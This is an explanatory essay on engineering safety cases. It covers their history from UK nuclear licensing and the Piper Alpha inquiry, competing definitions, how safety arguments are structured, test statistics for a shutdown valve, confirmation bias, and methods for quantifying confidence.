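# Safety Case as Argument, as Document and as Regulatory Regime

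## Three things called a safety case

A safety case is a justification, backed by evidence, for the claim that a hazardous system is safe enough to use. Oil companies write safety cases for offshore platforms, nuclear operators for reactors, and defence ministries for aircraft and ships. The practice developed mainly in Britain and has since spread to Australia, offshore oil across the European Union, and industries such as railways and air traffic control. A company with a safety case has to explain why the dangers of its own system are under control, whereas a company working under a rulebook can show that it followed the rules.

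Engineers, lawyers and officials use the term "safety case" in three senses. Some mean the argument, which is the reasoning that leads from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Others mean the written report that summarises the argument and its evidence for a reader such as a regulator. Others mean the regime, a body of law that allows an operator to run a hazardous system only once a regulator has accepted its safety case, and then requires the operator to do what it promised. Much of the disagreement over whether safety cases work is between people who are using the term in different senses.

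### From reactor licences to Piper Alpha

Nuclear power came first. Operators of British nuclear installations hold licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance to its inspectors, the licence conditions now require the holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The burden of proof already lay with the operator in the 1970s. In June 1975 MPs asked when planned reactors at Torness and Sizewell would get safety clearance. The minister answered that the electricity generating boards had to submit the detailed evidence for their licences, and that safety approval ran from design through a station's whole working life (Hansard, *Nuclear power stations*).

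The chemical industry followed after an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough in 1974 and killed 28 workers. That year Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, which gives employers a general duty to protect workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national safety regulator, was set up in 1975. A release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy in 1976 helped bring about a European directive on major accidents, which Britain implemented through the 1984 regulations known as CIMAH. These required operators of dangerous sites onshore, but not offshore, to write safety reports. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, points out that a CIMAH report only had to give certain information. Operators did not have to convince the regulator of anything, and the regulator did not have to accept the report.

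On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, he told a conference in 2013 that he had expected the inquiry to be about hardware but soon found that everything involved the management of safety.

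Cullen's findings came out on 12 November 1990, and Hansard (1990) records the energy secretary's summary of them to Parliament that afternoon. The explosion began in the gas compression module. The underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management control. Many of the men in the accommodation block might have lived if someone had told them to get out by any means they could. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well, and the company had not trained people properly for a major emergency. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly and found faults, some of which led to successful prosecutions. Cullen criticised the inspection system for putting too little weight on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

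The opposition's spokesman, Frank Dobson, drew a simpler lesson from the same findings. He said that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and he quoted Cullen's judgement that the inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led". The minister replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that Cullen had not questioned the inspection system on its own terms. The disagreement matters when measuring what safety cases achieved, because the reform changed both the method of regulation and the number of people doing it.

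Cullen made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reproduces the first, which was that the law should require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The operator would first systematically study what could go wrong. It would then have to demonstrate that its management system was adequate, that it had found and controlled the major hazards, and that people on board had a temporary refuge and a safe way off. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Operators would audit themselves, and the regulator would check the audits. A single body inside HSE would take over offshore safety, and new regulations would mostly set goals, although Cullen expected that some detailed rules would have to stay.

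So much responsibility fell to the operator because only the operator could make a management system work day to day. In a passage quoted in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* (Wendes, 1992), Cullen wrote that the exercise was primarily a way for each company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and "only secondarily" a way to show this to the regulator. Wendes, who was preparing these documents for BP at the time, admitted that the company found it hard to keep these priorities in order, and that its engineers were soon trying to guess what the regulator would want.

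The government immediately accepted all the recommendations. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took charge of offshore safety in April 1991. According to HSE, the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992 and took effect, with some transitional provisions, on 31 May 1993.

### Hazards, duty holders and goals

In this body of law, a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, such as flammable gas under pressure next to sleeping quarters. The duty holder is the company or person legally responsible for safety, which on an oil platform is the operator or owner.

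The duty is usually to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than to remove it entirely. In Barrell's account of the test, the duty holder weighs the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. If these are out of all proportion to the risk, the duty holder may leave the measure out. The measure is still required if they only somewhat outweigh its apparent benefit. The burden of proof is on the duty holder, who must be able to show that nothing reasonable remains undone. The courts had given the phrase its meaning over many years of compensation claims, and neither the 1974 Act nor the offshore regulations turned it into a formula.

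Prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment, design or procedure a company must use. After Piper Alpha, for example, the government made regulations requiring emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines. Goal-setting regulation specifies what the company must achieve and lets it choose the method. The temporary refuge was regulated this way. The duty holder decided what kind of refuge suited its platform, then had to demonstrate to HSE that the choice was adequate.

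In practice most regimes use both. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at HSE and later designed Australia's, makes this point in a review of a critical paper by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson had observed that a legal requirement to produce a safety case is itself a prescriptive rule. Wilkinson argues in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that this is true only "in a narrow, academic sense", because the duty holder still decides what arguments to present. Both have a point, since offshore law specifies in detail the topics that the report must cover but leaves most of the engineering answers to the company.

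### How old is the term?

The best-known accounts give different origins for the phrase "safety case", and one of them is inconsistent. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) traces the term to HSE. Wilkinson quotes one passage from that paper in which the term seems to have emerged from Cullen's inquiry, and another, one page later, in which the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 already requires operators "to create and maintain a safety case". An earlier paper, Wilkinson's *Safety cases*, places the concept well before Cullen, particularly in the nuclear field, but does not date the phrase.

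Cullen cannot have coined the phrase "safety case", because MPs used it in Parliament eleven years before his findings. In December 1979 the MP Renée Short asked the government to publish the "safety case documents" for a type of American-designed reactor. The minister, Norman Lamont, replied that the Central Electricity Generating Board would have to submit a safety case to the nuclear inspectorate to support any licence application, and had not yet done so (Hansard, 1979). Neither explained the phrase, so it was presumably familiar by then to people who followed nuclear power.

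The 1965 date is less certain. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the duty to produce a safety case comes from the licence conditions, which can change without any change to the Act under which the licence is granted. The minister who answered MPs in 1975 called what was evidently the same submission "detailed evidence". One answer proves little about what engineers called it among themselves, but the safest conclusion is that the duty is older than the name, and that the name was in public use by the end of the 1970s.

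In 1979, Lamont used "safety case" to mean the report that a company prepares and hands over. Cullen later took the term from nuclear licensing and made it the centre of a new system of law for another industry. Unsurprisingly, the term then came to mean the system as well.

### Six definitions side by side

In February 2014 the subject came up on a mailing list for safety engineers. Leveson had written there that the term had had a specific meaning for decades. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, replied with a collection of definitions that do not match. The message, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes* (the thread took its heading from a newspaper article), covers two sets of British regulations, the nuclear regulator's guidance, a European standard for railway signalling called EN 50129, the Ministry of Defence's standard Def Stan 00-56, and a definition of his own. Sorted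 by the kind of thing each one describes, they look like this:

| Where the definition comes from | What a safety case is | Argument? | Documents? | Legal requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore regulations, 2005 | A submission whose contents the law lists | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Railway regulations, 2003 | The same, for a railway | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear regulator's guide (an earlier revision) | A set of documents on radiological hazards and the measures against them, which should demonstrate ALARP | Yes, as the documents' purpose | Yes | Not here; licence conditions impose it |
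| EN 50129 | A "documented demonstration" that a product meets its specified safety requirements | Yes, but only about compliance | Yes | No |
| Def Stan 00-56 | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment | Yes | No | No |
| Ladkin | A rigorous argument that a system is acceptably safe, written out in specified documents with all its evidence | Yes | Yes | No |

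Ladkin counts the offshore and railway regulations as two separate meanings because one concerns pipes and drills and the other rails and locomotives. This seems wrong, because although the reports cover different subjects, both are documents that the law requires a company to produce. His broader conclusion still holds, since the remaining definitions do differ in kind.

EN 50129 has the narrowest definition. It requires a demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. If those requirements omit a hazard, a manufacturer could satisfy the definition with an unsafe product. Ladkin's own definition closes that gap by making acceptable safety the claim, and it also covers the system when it is switched off. It is deliberately broad. The documents need not be kept in one place, and Ladkin intends the definition to include the certification of airliners in America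 and Europe, whether or not anyone there uses the term.

The wording of the nuclear definition has since changed, but it still defines a safety case as documentation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) uses the term for the "totality of the documentation" that a duty holder develops to demonstrate high standards of safety, and also for any part of it that goes to the regulator. Under the guide, the documentation should contain a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, so the argument is one part of the safety case.

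Only the military standard gives the argument and the report separate names. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats the definition of a safety case as a structured argument, and defines a Safety Case Report as a document that summarises the arguments and evidence and records progress on the safety programme. But within a page or so, the same guidance also uses "safety case" in the other two senses, describing it as something that brings together all of a project's safety information and saying that the ministry has adopted "the Safety Case regime".

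None of the six definitions uses "safety case" to mean the whole regime, but practitioners do. Wilkinson's earlier paper says it will use the term to cover the various legislative requirements for such documents. Leveson's paper, which remarks that different definitions "seem to be rife", instead restricts "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe and uses "assurance case" as the general term. A reader who missed this difference would think the two papers were arguing about the same thing.

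### Each can exist without the others

If the three always came together, the distinction would be a matter for dictionaries. They do not.

| Combination | Example | Argument | Report | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument nobody submits | BP's hazard studies for new platforms, begun as company practice before the law asked for them | Yes | No | No |
| A report with no real argument | Files of hazard tables that never say how the tables bear on safety | No | Yes | Possibly |
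| A report no outside regulator accepts | Military equipment that the Ministry of Defence's own internal regulators approve | Yes | Yes | No |
| A strict safety programme with no safety case | The US Navy's SUBSAFE | No | No | No |

According to Wendes, BP's engineers had concluded some years earlier that good practice, approved standards and inspection were not enough to identify every way a major accident could happen, so they built hazard analysis into the design of new platforms. When safety cases became a legal requirement, preparing one for a new platform mostly meant compiling existing studies.

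Tim Kelly, a University of York researcher who developed a widely used way of drawing safety arguments, writes that a company can own a document called the Safety Case and have no safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) treats such empty reports as a common failing. It describes submissions with hundreds of pages of failure analysis in which the reader has to guess how any of it supports the conclusion.

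Critics of safety cases often hold up SUBSAFE as the alternative. The US Navy set up the programme after the submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It is deliberately limited to keeping the sea out of the hull and ensuring that the crew can recover if water gets in. The Navy prescribes what builders and maintainers must do for these purposes, and requires "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable facts such as measurements, test results and inspection records for particular components and work. The Navy does not certify a boat without this evidence, and auditors check that the records are true. Nobody has to write an overall argument that the submarine is safe. In the forty years after the programme began, the Navy lost one submarine at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

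That record is hard to wave away. It shows that an organisation can run a demanding safety programme for decades without an argument of the kind Kelly has in mind and without a regulator waiting to accept one. It also tells against a remark of Kelly's, that when people use the term for a logical concept, asking whether a system has a safety case amounts to asking whether it is acceptably safe. A submarine can be acceptably safe although nobody has argued the point. (Someone who takes Ladkin's wide definition might reply that the certification records, together with the reasoning behind the Navy's rules, are a safety case under another name. But then almost any serious certification would count, and the term would no longer mark out anything that people disagree about.)

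Wilkinson objects that the American nuclear submarine fleet has only a few classes of boat, all run by one organisation, while offshore oil has floating rigs, fixed platforms and production ships, nearly all of them different and run by many companies. He thinks prescription is possible for the submarines because they are so alike. This is a reasonable objection to copying SUBSAFE in the North Sea, but it doesn't show that submarines would be safer with a safety case.

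### Evidence about one, verdicts on another

Mistakes arise when someone applies a finding about the argument, the report or the regime to one of the others. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the accident inquiry found safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. That is strong evidence that an organisation can produce a report that does harm. It is much weaker evidence about a regime in which an independent regulator challenges the report, because the Nimrod was not operated under such a regime. Wilkinson complains, fairly, that Leveson's paper relies on this case while saying little about the regulator's role.

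Defenders make the same kind of mistake in the other direction. Suppose offshore accidents fell after 1993. The regime might deserve some of the credit, but it would be very hard to say how much was due to the argument, because so much else changed at the same time. Barrell reports that the government planned to raise funding for offshore regulation from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95, and that staff numbers at the new division more than doubled in its first year, from about 100 to 226. There were new rules on shutdown valves for pipelines, and a new law made it unfair dismissal to sack a worker for acting as a safety representative. Any of these changes might save lives even on a platform whose safety case was only a document. A rise in accidents would be equally hard to attribute to the argument.

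Complaints about length are objections to the safety case as a document. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants who work on these documents, describe offshore safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that are of little use to anyone but a regulator or a specialist. They say they do not want to abolish the regime, and they still think that preparing a safety case during design reduces the risk of a major accident.

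A criticism of a safety case regime may also apply only to a particular country or industry. Ladkin allows that there may be a good argument that Britain's offshore regime would not work in the American oil industry, but he points out that this argument would not obviously apply to the certification of American airliners. He regards that certification as a form of safety case too, and thinks it is pretty good on the whole, apart from its treatment of avionics software.

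A criticism of safety cases can apply to every meaning of the term. Replying to Ladkin on the same day, Andrew Rae of the University of York asked how far each of the main worries depends on which meaning is intended (Rae 2014, *NYTimes*). He wrote that the fear that companies will neglect good design practice depends on how much prescription comes with the safety case, and on whether the regulator can spot a departure from it. But if setting out an explicit case for safety makes people worse at noticing danger, he wrote, then confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes, is a problem under every meaning.

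## The argument: from evidence to a claim of safety

Rae's worry about confirmation bias concerns the reasoning itself, so it is easiest to judge with an actual argument in view. Take an invented example. An emergency shutdown valve sits where a gas pipeline reaches an offshore platform. If gas leaks or a fire starts, the valve should close and cut the platform off from the gas in the pipeline. The operator wants to show that the valve fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, where a demand is any occasion when it has to close. The argument might have these parts:

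| Part | In the valve argument |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The valve fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 |
| Context | Which valve, on which pipeline, at what pressures; "closing" means a full seal within 30 seconds |
| Reasoning step | If a valve passes enough realistic tests without failing, it very probably meets the target |
| Sub-claims | The valve passed enough tests; the tests were realistic; the crew would have noticed a failure |
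| Evidence | Test logs, pressure readings, calibration certificates for the gauges |
| Assumption | The operator will go on maintaining the valve as it did during the tests |

A sub-claim often needs sub-claims of its own. To show that the tests were realistic, for example, the engineers may have to compare the gas pressure during a test with the pressure in an emergency. Sub-claims are added until every branch of the argument ends in evidence. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes this structure as a hierarchy of steps, each of which justifies one claim from evidence, lower claims or both. The hierarchy need not be a tree, because one piece of evidence can support several steps. Evidence that a pressure gauge is accurate, for instance, might support half the test results.

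Assumptions differ from sub-claims in that people usually state them without offering evidence. Rushby argues that the logical difference is small, because the top claim needs all of its supports to be true. If a safety case relies on good maintenance and the operator stops greasing a valve, the top claim loses a support whether the engineers listed maintenance as an assumption or a sub-claim.

### Toulmin's model and the two notations

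Few safety arguments are proofs. A step is deductive if its sub-claims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only support it strongly. Thousands of successful tests do not guarantee that the valve will close next time, so the valve argument is inductive.

The engineers who first worked out how to write down such arguments drew on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the model's six elements, which fit the valve easily. The data are the test logs, and the claim is that the valve meets the target of 1 in 1,000. The warrant is the reason the logs bear on the claim, namely that the tests resemble emergencies. Backing is whatever supports the warrant, such as a study of the loads on the valve. A qualifier gives the strength of the claim ("with 95% confidence"), and a rebuttal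 is a condition under which the claim would not hold ("unless heat from a fire jams the valve").

Hawkins, of the University of York, regards this model as the foundation of every notation for safety arguments. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, thinks its influence has been unfortunate. In logic, anyone who accepts A, and that A implies B, must accept B, whatever A and B are about. Toulmin was interested in subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up this separation between reasoning and its subject. Rushby would adjust classical logic to allow inductive steps, but not abandon it. In practice, the dispute suggests two useful questions for the valve's designers. An engineer who follows Rushby will keep asking what would have to be added to make a step conclusive, while one who uses Toulmin's rebuttal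 will ask when the step would fail.

Two notations are widely used: Kelly's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which came from Adelard, a London consultancy. A GSN diagram shows claims as "goals", reasoning steps as "strategies" and evidence as "solutions", with further symbols for context and assumptions. A CAE diagram shows much the same things in different shapes, with the arrows pointing the other way. Rushby considers the difference in emphasis more important, with CAE users writing more about why each step is justified and GSN users relying more on the diagram to convey the argument.

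Kelly's method for building a GSN argument has six steps, which Hawkins illustrates with an insulin pump. The engineer first states the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The second step is to define which pump is meant, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means (here, that all risks are ALARP). The third is to choose a strategy, here to deal with each identified hazard in turn, and the fourth is to state what the strategy depends on, here a list of hazards kept in a log. The fifth step turns the strategy into new claims that the pump's designers have dealt adequately with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The engineer repeats the cycle for each new claim. When a claim doesn't need to be broken down further, the engineer takes the sixth step and refers directly to the evidence for it.

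A tidy diagram can still be ambiguous. Rushby complains that neither notation fully defines what its elements mean, and that in 2015 GSN users were still debating how to interpret the symbol for context. Ambiguity is a serious problem in a large argument because different people write different parts. For example, the team that tests the valve may take "closed" to mean that the stem has moved, while the team that models a gas fire takes it to mean that no gas gets through. Their parts of the argument will appear to fit together, even though the valve test hasn't shown that the gas is shut off.

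### What 2,995 successful tests can show

How many tests does the valve need? Let *p* be the probability that it fails on any one demand. If each test is independent of the others, the probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers want a run of successes so long that a valve no better than the target would rarely manage it. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, they need

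(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1/1,000 this gives 2,994.2, so the valve must pass 2,995 tests without a failure. For *p* = 1/10,000 it must pass 29,956. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests is three divided by the target. If the valve fails once, the requirement for *p* = 1/1,000 rises to about 4,740 tests.

In statistical terms, the 2,995 tests support the claim at 95% confidence. This means that a valve that fails once in 1,000 demands, or more often, would pass all the tests at most one time in twenty. The probability that the claim is true is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the tests.

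If the crew tests one valve once a month, 2,995 tests take 250 years. The operator would therefore have to pool the records of many valves. A hundred of them would supply the tests in two and a half years, or in 25 years for the stricter target. Pooling adds one more assumption to those already in the calculation:

| What the arithmetic assumes | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Tests resemble real demands | Crews test in calm conditions at low flow; the real demand comes at full pressure, with fire heating the valve |
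| The valve does not age | Seals harden and corrosion builds up, so a record from the early years flatters an old valve |
| Each test is independent | One technician sets up every valve, and makes the same mistake each time |
| The pooled valves are alike | Some come from a different supplier or carry dirtier gas |
| The crew would notice a failure | The indicator shows that the stem has moved while gas leaks past the seal |
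| The log includes every failure | A valve sticks, the crew frees it and repeats the test, and only the second result goes in the log |

None of these shows up in the number 2,995. Suppose 1 real demand in 50 comes during a fire close to the valve, and the valve jams in half of those fires. The valve would then fail on 1 real demand in 100 from this cause alone, which is ten times the target rate, and it could still pass every calm-weather test. More tests of the same kind would raise the confidence figure without making the valve safer.

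Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out a similar argument for software that has passed random tests. The argument requires a reliable way of telling right results from wrong ones, a sound test procedure, and assurance that the tested software is the software in use. They add a further claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests. Engineers can check the first three, but the last is harder to establish, for the valve as much as for software, because it concerns possibilities that nobody has thought of, and the table above could easily be missing a row for one of them.

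### The unrecorded argument behind a standard

For some systems, the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate by testing. Aviation authorities want the most dangerous kinds of failure in an airliner to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Software makers instead follow a standard. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the one then in force, DO-178B, which listed 66 objectives for reviewing, testing and documenting software. All 66 applied to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 28 applied to software at the lowest level that had any objectives.

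A company that meets the objectives has produced plenty of evidence, and regulations supply the claim. According to Rushby, the people who write a standard in effect construct the argument between the two, in a generic form that covers a whole class of systems. This argument presumably shapes their debate over what evidence to require, but they generally don't state it explicitly or record it.

The gap causes trouble when a company wants to use a different method. DO-178B allowed this if the method met the "intent" of an objective, but the intent of most objectives was not written down. One objective called for tests, derived from the requirements, that exercise the program's decisions very thoroughly. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but Rushby points out two others, which are to force the company to write very detailed requirements and to expose code that no requirement calls for.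 A substitute that achieved only the first purpose might look equivalent but let through problems that the original would have caught. More importantly, DO-178B did not explain why meeting more of its 66 objectives, which are all about whether the software is correct, should make failure rarer.

None of this shows that the standard was bad. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements, which the standard does not cover. He credits this partly to the industry's caution, its careful investigation of accidents and the similarity of one airliner to the next. A standard also passes on the experience of many people, and a company arguing from scratch may have nothing comparable. But Rushby argues that anyone who relies on a standard is also relying on an argument, and has less chance to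 inspect it. If a standard suits a particular system badly, nobody may notice, because the company only has to show that it met the standard.

### Looking for agreement

In Embedded's interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, Chris Hobbs, a safety specialist at the software company BlackBerry QNX, describes a number puzzle he uses to demonstrate confirmation bias. It resembles an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Hobbs shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to find the rule by proposing further numbers. They try 12, 14 and 16, and he tells them that all three fit. They say, wrongly, that the rule is even numbers, and carry on with 18, 20 and 22. Some groups have got past 40 before somebody suggests 137. That fits too, because the rule is only that each number is larger than the last.

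An engineer who sets out to show that a valve is reliable can easily find successful tests and add them to the argument. A maintenance note about a similar valve that stuck on another platform is useful only to someone looking for ways the valve could fail. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by members of a British network of safety engineers, concedes that the usual definitions encourage this bias. People asked to demonstrate safety collect evidence that supports the conclusion and put less effort into finding evidence that undermines it, whereas in court somebody else argues the other side. The working group quotes a warning from Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, that users of GSN and CAE may end up "assuming the conclusion" when they ought to be analysing the risk.

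The notation used for a safety argument may itself contribute to confirmation bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation influences the argument's structure. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. The cautious wording seems right, because a difference in structure doesn't show that anyone missed a hazard. It is also hard to separate the effect of the symbols from the effect of the starting point, since someone drawing a GSN diagram normally begins by writing down that the system is safe.

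In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply to Leveson, Ladkin (2014) doubts that confirmation bias is the correct diagnosis. He insists on what he takes to be the term's original meaning, in which a person believes something, acts as if it were true, experiences the world accordingly, and ends up believing it more for that reason alone. He agrees that accepting a safety argument because it is hundreds of pages long and honest people worked hard on it is also a bias, but says it is a different one that needs its own name. In another message under the same heading, he adds that in decades of teaching logic he has not seen confirmation bias systematically affect how people assess arguments once they have learned to do so.

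His first point is mostly about words, but it does separate authors who look for the wrong evidence from readers who are too impressed by the volume of evidence, and these problems need different remedies. His second rests on personal experience with people assessing arguments already in front of them, which is little evidence about the engineer who never looked for the maintenance note.

### Branches nobody drew

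A fair-minded reader can still miss what is absent from the page. The classic demonstration dates from 1978 and is reprinted as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven main branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and the last was "all other problems". The mechanics had to imagine 100 cars that would not start and estimate how many belonged to each branch. A second group got a tree with three of the main branches missing.

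The causes on the missing branches still existed, so the second group should have moved all of those cars into "all other problems". That category grew by only about half as much as it should have. People who were not mechanics did worse.

Later studies examined why this happens and whether expertise prevents it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and found that the main problem was availability, meaning that causes left off the diagram come less readily to mind. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to added to the problem. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laymen, participants who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

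These experiments concerned cars and estimates of frequency, not safety arguments, so applying them here requires a small extrapolation. The insulin pump argument addresses the hazards in a log one by one. If the log omits a hazard, the diagram shows no gap, and every branch can still end in good evidence. An expert reviewer will notice some omissions but may miss others, as the expert mechanics did in the experiments.

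Branches can also share a weakness that the diagram does not show. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, describe a company that discovered, after issuing its safety argument, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on results throughout the tree. For an example railway system with 42 items of evidence, they recorded who had produced and approved each item, when, and with what equipment, then used a program to search for shared dependencies. One reviewer had approved almost all of the verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut the calculated confidence in the top claim by about two thirds.

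### Putting a number on confidence

That calculation needs a number for confidence in the first place. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna give the example of an algorithm with two pieces of evidence behind it, some test results and a mathematical proof. The engineers are 90% confident that the test results are right, but think tests alone give only 17% support to the claim that the algorithm is correct. They are only 50% confident in the proof, which nobody has checked, but if it is right it supports the claim fully. Leaving aside any confidence they had beforehand, the combined figure is

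1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17)(1 − 0.50 × 1.00) = 0.5765.

The calculation does at least show that checking the proof would help far more than running extra tests. But 57.65% looks like a measurement, and it came from four guesses. Hobbs, who has used such methods for years, parodies this false precision by imagining someone who enters "about 60%" and "about 75%" and gets 78.73662772635%. He and his colleagues try to avoid it by looking only at how much the result changes when an input does.

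Others have proposed using such numbers to help decide whether an argument is good enough. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link uncertain statements by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence. One used weighted averages.

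For each proposal, they asked what evidence its inventors had offered that it worked. They then tried to reproduce the inventors' own example, to check that they understood the method, and looked for a case where the method gave an implausible answer. Where they could, they changed the example only slightly and kept its weights and rules, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse.

Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for ten of the twelve methods and found counterexamples to nine. Only two methods had been empirically assessed by their inventors. Most inventors had simply shown one example in which the answer looked reasonable. The lack of counterexamples to the other three methods does not vindicate them, because Graydon and Holloway had no reproduced example to work from for two of them.

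Averaging, in particular, can mislead. One of the Bayesian proposals calculated confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. A flawless proof that software meets the wrong specification is worthless, but it still raises the average. Likewise, if an argument gives ten hazards equal weight and has perfect evidence for nine and none for the tenth, the average is 90%, even though the tenth might be the one that kills people.

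Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. One counterexample does not prove that a method is worse than unaided judgement, and they accept that a flawed method might still do better on average. Finding out would take controlled experiments or historical studies, not just worked examples.

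### Arguing against the system

The main reply to these problems is to make people write down the case against the safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt part of an argument a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report that this model of valve jammed in a fire. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the valve may have passed its tests only in calm conditions. Under Assurance 2.0, their proposed reform of assurance cases, engineers search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and record how they dealt with each. They can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false.

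Evidence has to pass a stricter test as well. Supporting the claim is not enough, because weak evidence can fit the claim and its opposite equally well. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, P(*e*|*c*), with how likely it would be if the claim were false, P(*e*|¬*c*). One measure of the difference is

[P(*e*|*c*) − P(*e*|¬*c*)] / [P(*e*|*c*) + P(*e*|¬*c*)].

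A valve that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests, while one that fails once in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The measure comes to 0.87, close to its maximum of 1, so passing is strong evidence that the valve is the better of the two. But if no test involved a fire, the tests can't distinguish a valve that works in a fire from one that jams in a fire but is otherwise just as good. Both have the same chance of passing, so the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating real figures, and think that judging the chances roughly, as "high" or "low", brings much of the benefit.

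They also want every reasoning step to be deductive where possible, which forces engineers to state the missing conditions. For example, an argument that goes hazard by hazard would need a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the list of hazards is complete. Stating that claim doesn't find a missing hazard, but it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge, which the mechanics did not have.

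In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022, revised 2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. They would separately assess the strength of the positive argument, the doubts that people raised and resolved, and the doubts that remain. For example, if engineers design a system to survive two faults, a third could still occur. Somebody has to judge how likely and how harmful that would be, consciously decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities only for an argument that has already passed a logical check, which should prevent a high average from hiding a missing branch. Finally, the evaluators write a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the argument and their decision.

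The notations have moved in the same direction. The third version of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) added ways to draw counter-arguments, which made more room for Toulmin's rebuttals. Hawkins thinks that better practice matters more than better notation. In his method, engineers stop after adding each layer of claims, look for possible challenges and deal with them before adding the next. An independent review follows once the argument is ready. Bloomfield and Rushby also value outside reviewers, but point out that these reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

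Hawkins illustrates his method with a simplified insulin pump, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain theirs largely through small examples. By the standard that Graydon and Holloway applied to confidence calculations, such examples show that a method is workable, but not whether it catches more errors than ordinary practice.

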